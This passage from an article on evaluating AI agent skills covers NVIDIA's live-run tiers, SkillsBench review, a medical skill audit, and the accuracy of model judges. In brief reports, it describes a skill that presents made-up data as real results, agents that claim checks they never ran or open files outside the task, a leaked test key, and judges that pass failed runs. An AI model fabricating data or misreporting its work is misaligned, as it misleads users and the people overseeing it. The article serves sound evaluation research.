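Only the third tier can show whether the skill helps. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA of the method behind that tier, tested whether reviews of a skill's files alone could replace it. For 62 skills, it compared the gain in live runs with two scores based on the files, one from fixed rules and one from a model judge. Both correlations were close to zero (−0.02 and −0.03). Noise in the live results would weaken any correlation, and 62 skills are too few to rule out a modest one. Still, a reviewer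 who has only read a skill has little basis for saying that it works.

The test tasks for live runs are not independent of the skill. NVIDIA's software can generate them from the skill's own files, but tasks made this way are likely to miss whatever the skill leaves out. A skill's author can also write the tasks, and the author's instructions override anything the software generates. This makes sense for catching regressions, since the author knows what the skill is for, but it also gives the author control over the tasks used to evaluate the skill.

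An optional step updates the tests after a first round. If the agent's final answer fits the author's intentions, it replaces the reference answer. Kevin and colleagues report that the judges' scores vary less afterwards, as one would expect when the reference comes from the agent, whether or not the answer is right. If the skill led the agent to a wrong answer, later runs with the skill would match the reference and correct runs without it would not, so the tests would show a false gain.

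A marketplace can run the tests itself. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, is trying this on its skill marketplace, ClawHub, for official organisations. The marketplace runs NVIDIA's third tier and displays the results with and without each skill, so users don't have to rely on the author's private runs.

### SkillsBench's reviewers, and separate authors for task and skill

For the first version of SkillsBench, 105 contributors submitted 322 candidate tasks with their skills, and reviewers accepted 86 (26.7%). They checked whether the data was valid, the task was realistic, the solution and skill were good, and the test was hard to cheat. By the current version, 142 contributors had made 400 submissions. The SkillsBench paper says that each submission must pass four automatic checks: that no files are missing or malformed, that the reference solution works, that a person wrote the instructions,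 and that the skills don't leak the solution. A maintainer then spends at least 30 minutes on it.

Contributors gain co-authorship when their task is accepted, so it matters that someone else decides which tasks to accept. The acceptance rate is low, but that doesn't show that reviewers rejected the right submissions. When *SkillsBench Review* examined the benchmark, it contained the hedge-fund skill with a script for exactly the two quarters in its task.

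*SkillsBench Review* proposes that one person write the task and another write the skill. The task's author specifies the field, the input files and the conditions for success. The skill's author sees only a general description, such as comparing quarterly Form 13F filings to find changes in hedge funds' positions. Because they don't know which two quarters the task covers, they can't write a script for those quarters and have to write instructions for any pair, which is what a later user needs.

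This arrangement costs more, since it takes two experts instead of one. It also makes a poor result harder to interpret. If the skill doesn't help, its instructions may be bad, or the description may have been too vague for anyone to write good ones. *SkillsBench Review* also lets the skill's author work from example tasks instead of a description. The examples would have to differ from the test tasks, for the same reason that an optimiser must not have access to its held-out tasks.

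### An audit of 75 medical research skills

The most complete comparison between an automatic reviewer and human experts comes from medicine. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that decides whether a medical research skill is ready for release. A script and a Claude-based agent carry out the audit, which combines two sets of vetoes with a score.

The first set concerns the software. The auditor rejects a skill that crashes in more than 20% of runs, lacks the required structure, gives results that nobody can reproduce, or contains a serious security hole. An agent then uses the skill on three, five or seven test inputs, depending on how complex the skill is. The second set of vetoes concerns the science. It rejects skills that invent citations or data, offer diagnoses, make basic errors of method such as treating correlation as causation, or generate code that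 doesn't run. (Skills in the general category skip this second set.)

A skill that survives both sets gets a score out of 100:

final score = 0.4 × static score + 0.6 × dynamic score

The static score rates the skill's files on 25 criteria. The dynamic score is the average over the test inputs, with 40 points for general quality and 60 for criteria specific to the type of work. A skill is rated "Production Ready" at 85 or more, "Limited Release" at 75 to 84, "Beta Only" at 60 to 74, and "Reject" below 60.

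The weights allow good files to make up for poor results. A skill with a perfect static score needs a dynamic score of only 59 to earn a Limited Release, and 34 to reach Beta Only. The vetoes are meant to stop the worst failures from passing this way. They caught six skills whose documentation seemed complete but whose generated code didn't work.

Hou and colleagues audited 75 skills, 15 in each of five categories. Two experts independently reviewed each skill, with two people sharing one of the reviewer roles. The experts' average score was 72.4, and their combined verdicts rated 17 skills Production Ready, 15 Limited Release, 31 Beta Only and 12 Reject. One rejected skill, for forecasting trends in research funding, presented made-up data as real database results.

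This is how far the verdicts agreed:

| | Auditor and combined experts | One expert and the other |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on scores (intraclass correlation) | 0.449 | 0.300 |
| Agreement on grades (weighted kappa) | 0.215 | 0.270 |
| Same grade | 29.3% | 37.3% |
| Same or neighbouring grade | 82.7% | 74.7% |

An intraclass correlation of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means no agreement. Weighted kappa measures agreement on grades beyond chance, counting grades that are close as partial agreement.

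Hou and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the auditor agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. This comparison favours the auditor because its scores are set against the average of two experts, which is less noisy than one expert's scores. A third expert as inconsistent as the first two would be expected to reach about 0.36 against that average. The auditor's remaining advantage is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for its figure runs from 0.25 to 0.61.

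Neither column is impressive on grades, which decide whether a skill gets released. A reviewer who labelled every skill Beta Only without opening it would have matched the combined verdict 41.3% of the time, and one who labelled every skill Limited Release would have been within one grade of it 84% of the time.

The auditor did better at the bottom of the scale. Hou and colleagues report that it would have stopped all 12 skills that the experts rejected, seven by veto and five by low scores. The vetoes also lowered the scores of some skills that the experts liked, and in the most extreme case the auditor's score was 42.7 points below theirs.

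Agreement varied widely by type of work. For academic writing, the correlation was −0.567, so the skills the experts preferred tended to get lower scores from the auditor. The auditor penalised long texts and treated regular paragraph structure and cautious wording as signs of machine writing, while the experts saw them as good scientific style. The paper's abstract lists protocol design as having the best agreement, at 0.551, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to literature review, and protocol design reached only 0.232. The sfigure for protocol design is low partly because those skills were similar, and the experts gave nearly all of them high scores, which left few differences to agree on.

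The study is also weak on the last part of independence. Most of the team work for AIPOCH, a company that publishes the auditor and the current versions of the 75 skills. The finding that 57% of the skills fell below Limited Release is unflattering to the company, but it concerns old versions that have since been replaced. Those versions are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the audit.

### How well model judges spot failed runs

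Human review is slow, so many of these systems use a language model as the judge. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. The judges received the task, the agent's full trajectory, its skills and the files it produced, and had to decide whether the run had succeeded. The correct answers came from SkillsBench's verifiers. The test set has 203 runs from 14 tasks; 47 runs succeeded and 156 failed.

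| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 79% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.3% | 68% | 15% |
| Majority vote of these three | 42.9% | 70% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that can inspect the files | 43.8% | 67% | 19% |
| The same agent with a refined skill for judging | 58.6% | 46% | 28% |

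(The last two columns follow from the precision and recall that Han and colleagues report.)

A judge that failed every run without looking would have been right 77% of the time. It would be useless, but the comparison shows how many failed runs these models mistook for successes. Error rates this high would also hide most of a skill's effect. If the error rates are the same with and without the skill, the formula for imperfect verifiers implies that a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, about 5 with the best judge in the table, and a slight loss with GPT-5.2.

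Voting didn't help because a majority vote is more accurate than its members only if each of them is usually right. Each of the three models passed more than half of the failed runs, so a vote would have passed most of those runs even if the models had made their mistakes independently.

The test is harder than ordinary reviewing in one respect, because Han and colleagues left out tasks on which every run passed or every run failed, and those may include the easiest to judge. The judges are several releases behind the best current models. SkillsBench's verifiers can also be wrong, so a judge may be marked wrong for a correct verdict.

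The best judge in the table used a skill with instructions for planning what to inspect and recording the evidence. An automatic process revised those instructions based on mistaken verdicts on other tasks. This judge still misjudged four runs in ten, so it was not reliable enough to certify a skill, but it was useful for choosing between attempts. When it picked one run out of ten for each task, the chosen run succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for a run picked at random.

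### Strict judges, lenient judges and judges that always say four

Model judges also differ in how strictly they score. Kevin and colleagues had three models score the written instructions of 145 skills, and the strictest and most lenient differed by about 1.5 points out of 10. If the passing score is 7, a skill that gets 7.5 from the lenient judge could get 6 from the strict one and fail. The judges ranked the skills in largely the same order, so skills can still be compared if one judge scores them all. Kevin and colleagues haven't measured how closely judges agree about live runs, or how closely they agree with people.

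A judge can also give most skills the same score. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 216,938 skills, of which an automatic system wrote 114,565 from research papers and technical sources. GPT-5.2 scored each of these from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, usefulness and evidence. It gave 82.1% of them exactly 4, and the average score was 3.91.

With that many fours, two skills picked at random get the same score at least 67% of the time, so the score usually can't show which is better. It also filters out few skills, since the library's minimum score of 3 removes only about 3% of those the system writes. Sha and colleagues attribute the pattern to known biases of model judges, which tend to give high scores. The skills may also really be alike, since one system wrote them all from the same templates. Sha and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of a sample,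 which would help settle this.

### Why a second call to the same model is only partly independent

The easiest reviewer to set up is a new session of the model that wrote the skill. It is somewhat independent because its context doesn't include the writer's reasoning or an earlier answer to defend, and it can compare versions without being told which is which.

But the two sessions share their training, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and the same standards for good work. On SkillsBench's flood task, agents without the skill often fitted the wrong probability distribution. If such an agent wrote a skill that recommended the wrong distribution, a reviewer based on the same model might well approve it. Blinding doesn't prevent this or stop a judge from favoring the style of its own model family. *SkillsBench Review* lists inflated scores for related models among the known biases of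 model judges.

Adding more sessions of the same model has a limited effect. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a skill. If a second reviewer independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. But if half of the errors one session misses, 10% of the total, are ones that no session of the model can recognise, two sessions miss about 11% and a hundred still miss 10%.

A model from another company probably shares fewer of these blind spots, though it may have learned from much of the same text. A program that computes the right answer, or a specialist who knows it, is more useful for catching factual errors than another model's opinion.

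### What review costs, and how it fails

*SkillsBench Review* mentions a benchmark that paid experts with doctorates about $95 an hour. At that rate, reading 60 trajectories for ten minutes each would cost $950. Blind comparisons need a larger sample. If an agent's work is better with the skill 60% of the time, a review needs about 194 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 15 minutes each, they would cost about $4,600.

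Automatic review adds up too. The number of runs needed is

2 × skills × harnesses × test tasks × attempts per task

where the 2 is for running everything with and without the skill. A company with 50 skills, two harnesses, ten tasks per skill and three attempts needs 6,000 runs, and it may need them again whenever the model changes. Kevin and colleagues therefore check the files after every change, but keep live runs for skills that are about to be released, carry high risks or worry a reviewer.

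Even with expert reviewers, the verdict on a skill can depend partly on who reviews it. The two experts in the medical study differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most, and they chose different grades so often that 64% of the skills needed a further decision. They had no practice session to agree on standards, but Hou and colleagues plan to add one, along with examples of each grade.

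An author can commission several reviews and quote only the favorable ones. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a certain bad skill, an author who asks five reviewers has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. This is the same problem as showcasing only successful runs, and it has the same remedy, which is that the author has to disclose how many reviews they commissioned and what each one concluded.

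An otherwise independent reviewer who sees only trajectories that the author picked can judge the skill's success rate no better than the viewer of a showcase. Publishing all the runs solves part of this problem, but the reviewer should also be able to add scenarios and run the skill on them. Otherwise, a scenario-level floor can't catch a failure in a scenario the author left out.

A reviewer whom the author pays has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks. Authors tend to go back to reviewers who passed their last skill, so strict reviewers lose work. It is safer for a marketplace or the skill's users to choose the reviewer and pay the same fee whatever the verdict. Authors could still contribute to a common fund, as long as they have no say in who reviews their own skill. An author's own employees face the same pressure, which is a reason to trust outside tests of a company's skills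 more than the company's own tests.

### Errors that only the full trajectories show

Even a careful, independent reviewer will miss some errors if they see only the final files. NVIDIA's researchers found such an error in a public skill for preparing an agent's transcripts, after planting a fake access key in the material to see whether it would leak. A script in the skill copied the key into an intermediate file, and the agent removed it only from the final one. The run got full marks for accuracy, and an earlier review of the skill's files had found no problems in 11 checks. The key was discovered only when a grader looked at the intermediate file. This was a single pair of runs, but a real key would have been left where others might find it.

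Made-up data can look just like real data in a finished report, as with the funding forecaster, but the record of a run also shows whether the agent ever contacted the database it cites. The record can reveal other errors too, such as skipping a confirmation, opening files outside the task's folder, or claiming a check that never took place. In one of NVIDIA's runs, an agent correctly worked out why a login was failing but didn't repeat the login test afterwards.

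Other errors are already visible, and the trajectory explains them. Google's travel agent, for example, gave customers the old dates in its replies. Its trajectory showed that in three of the four failures it had stored the correct information, so the developers knew to fix how it wrote the final message.

Reviewers need context to interpret these records correctly. One of Google's graders marked the travel agent down for using forbidden tools, but the tools were legitimate and the grader hadn't been given the list of allowed ones. Reviewers also need a usable record of each run. Kevin and colleagues had no usable trajectory for 55 of their 2,077 scored results, so reviewers can't check those runs for a leaked key or a skipped confirmation.
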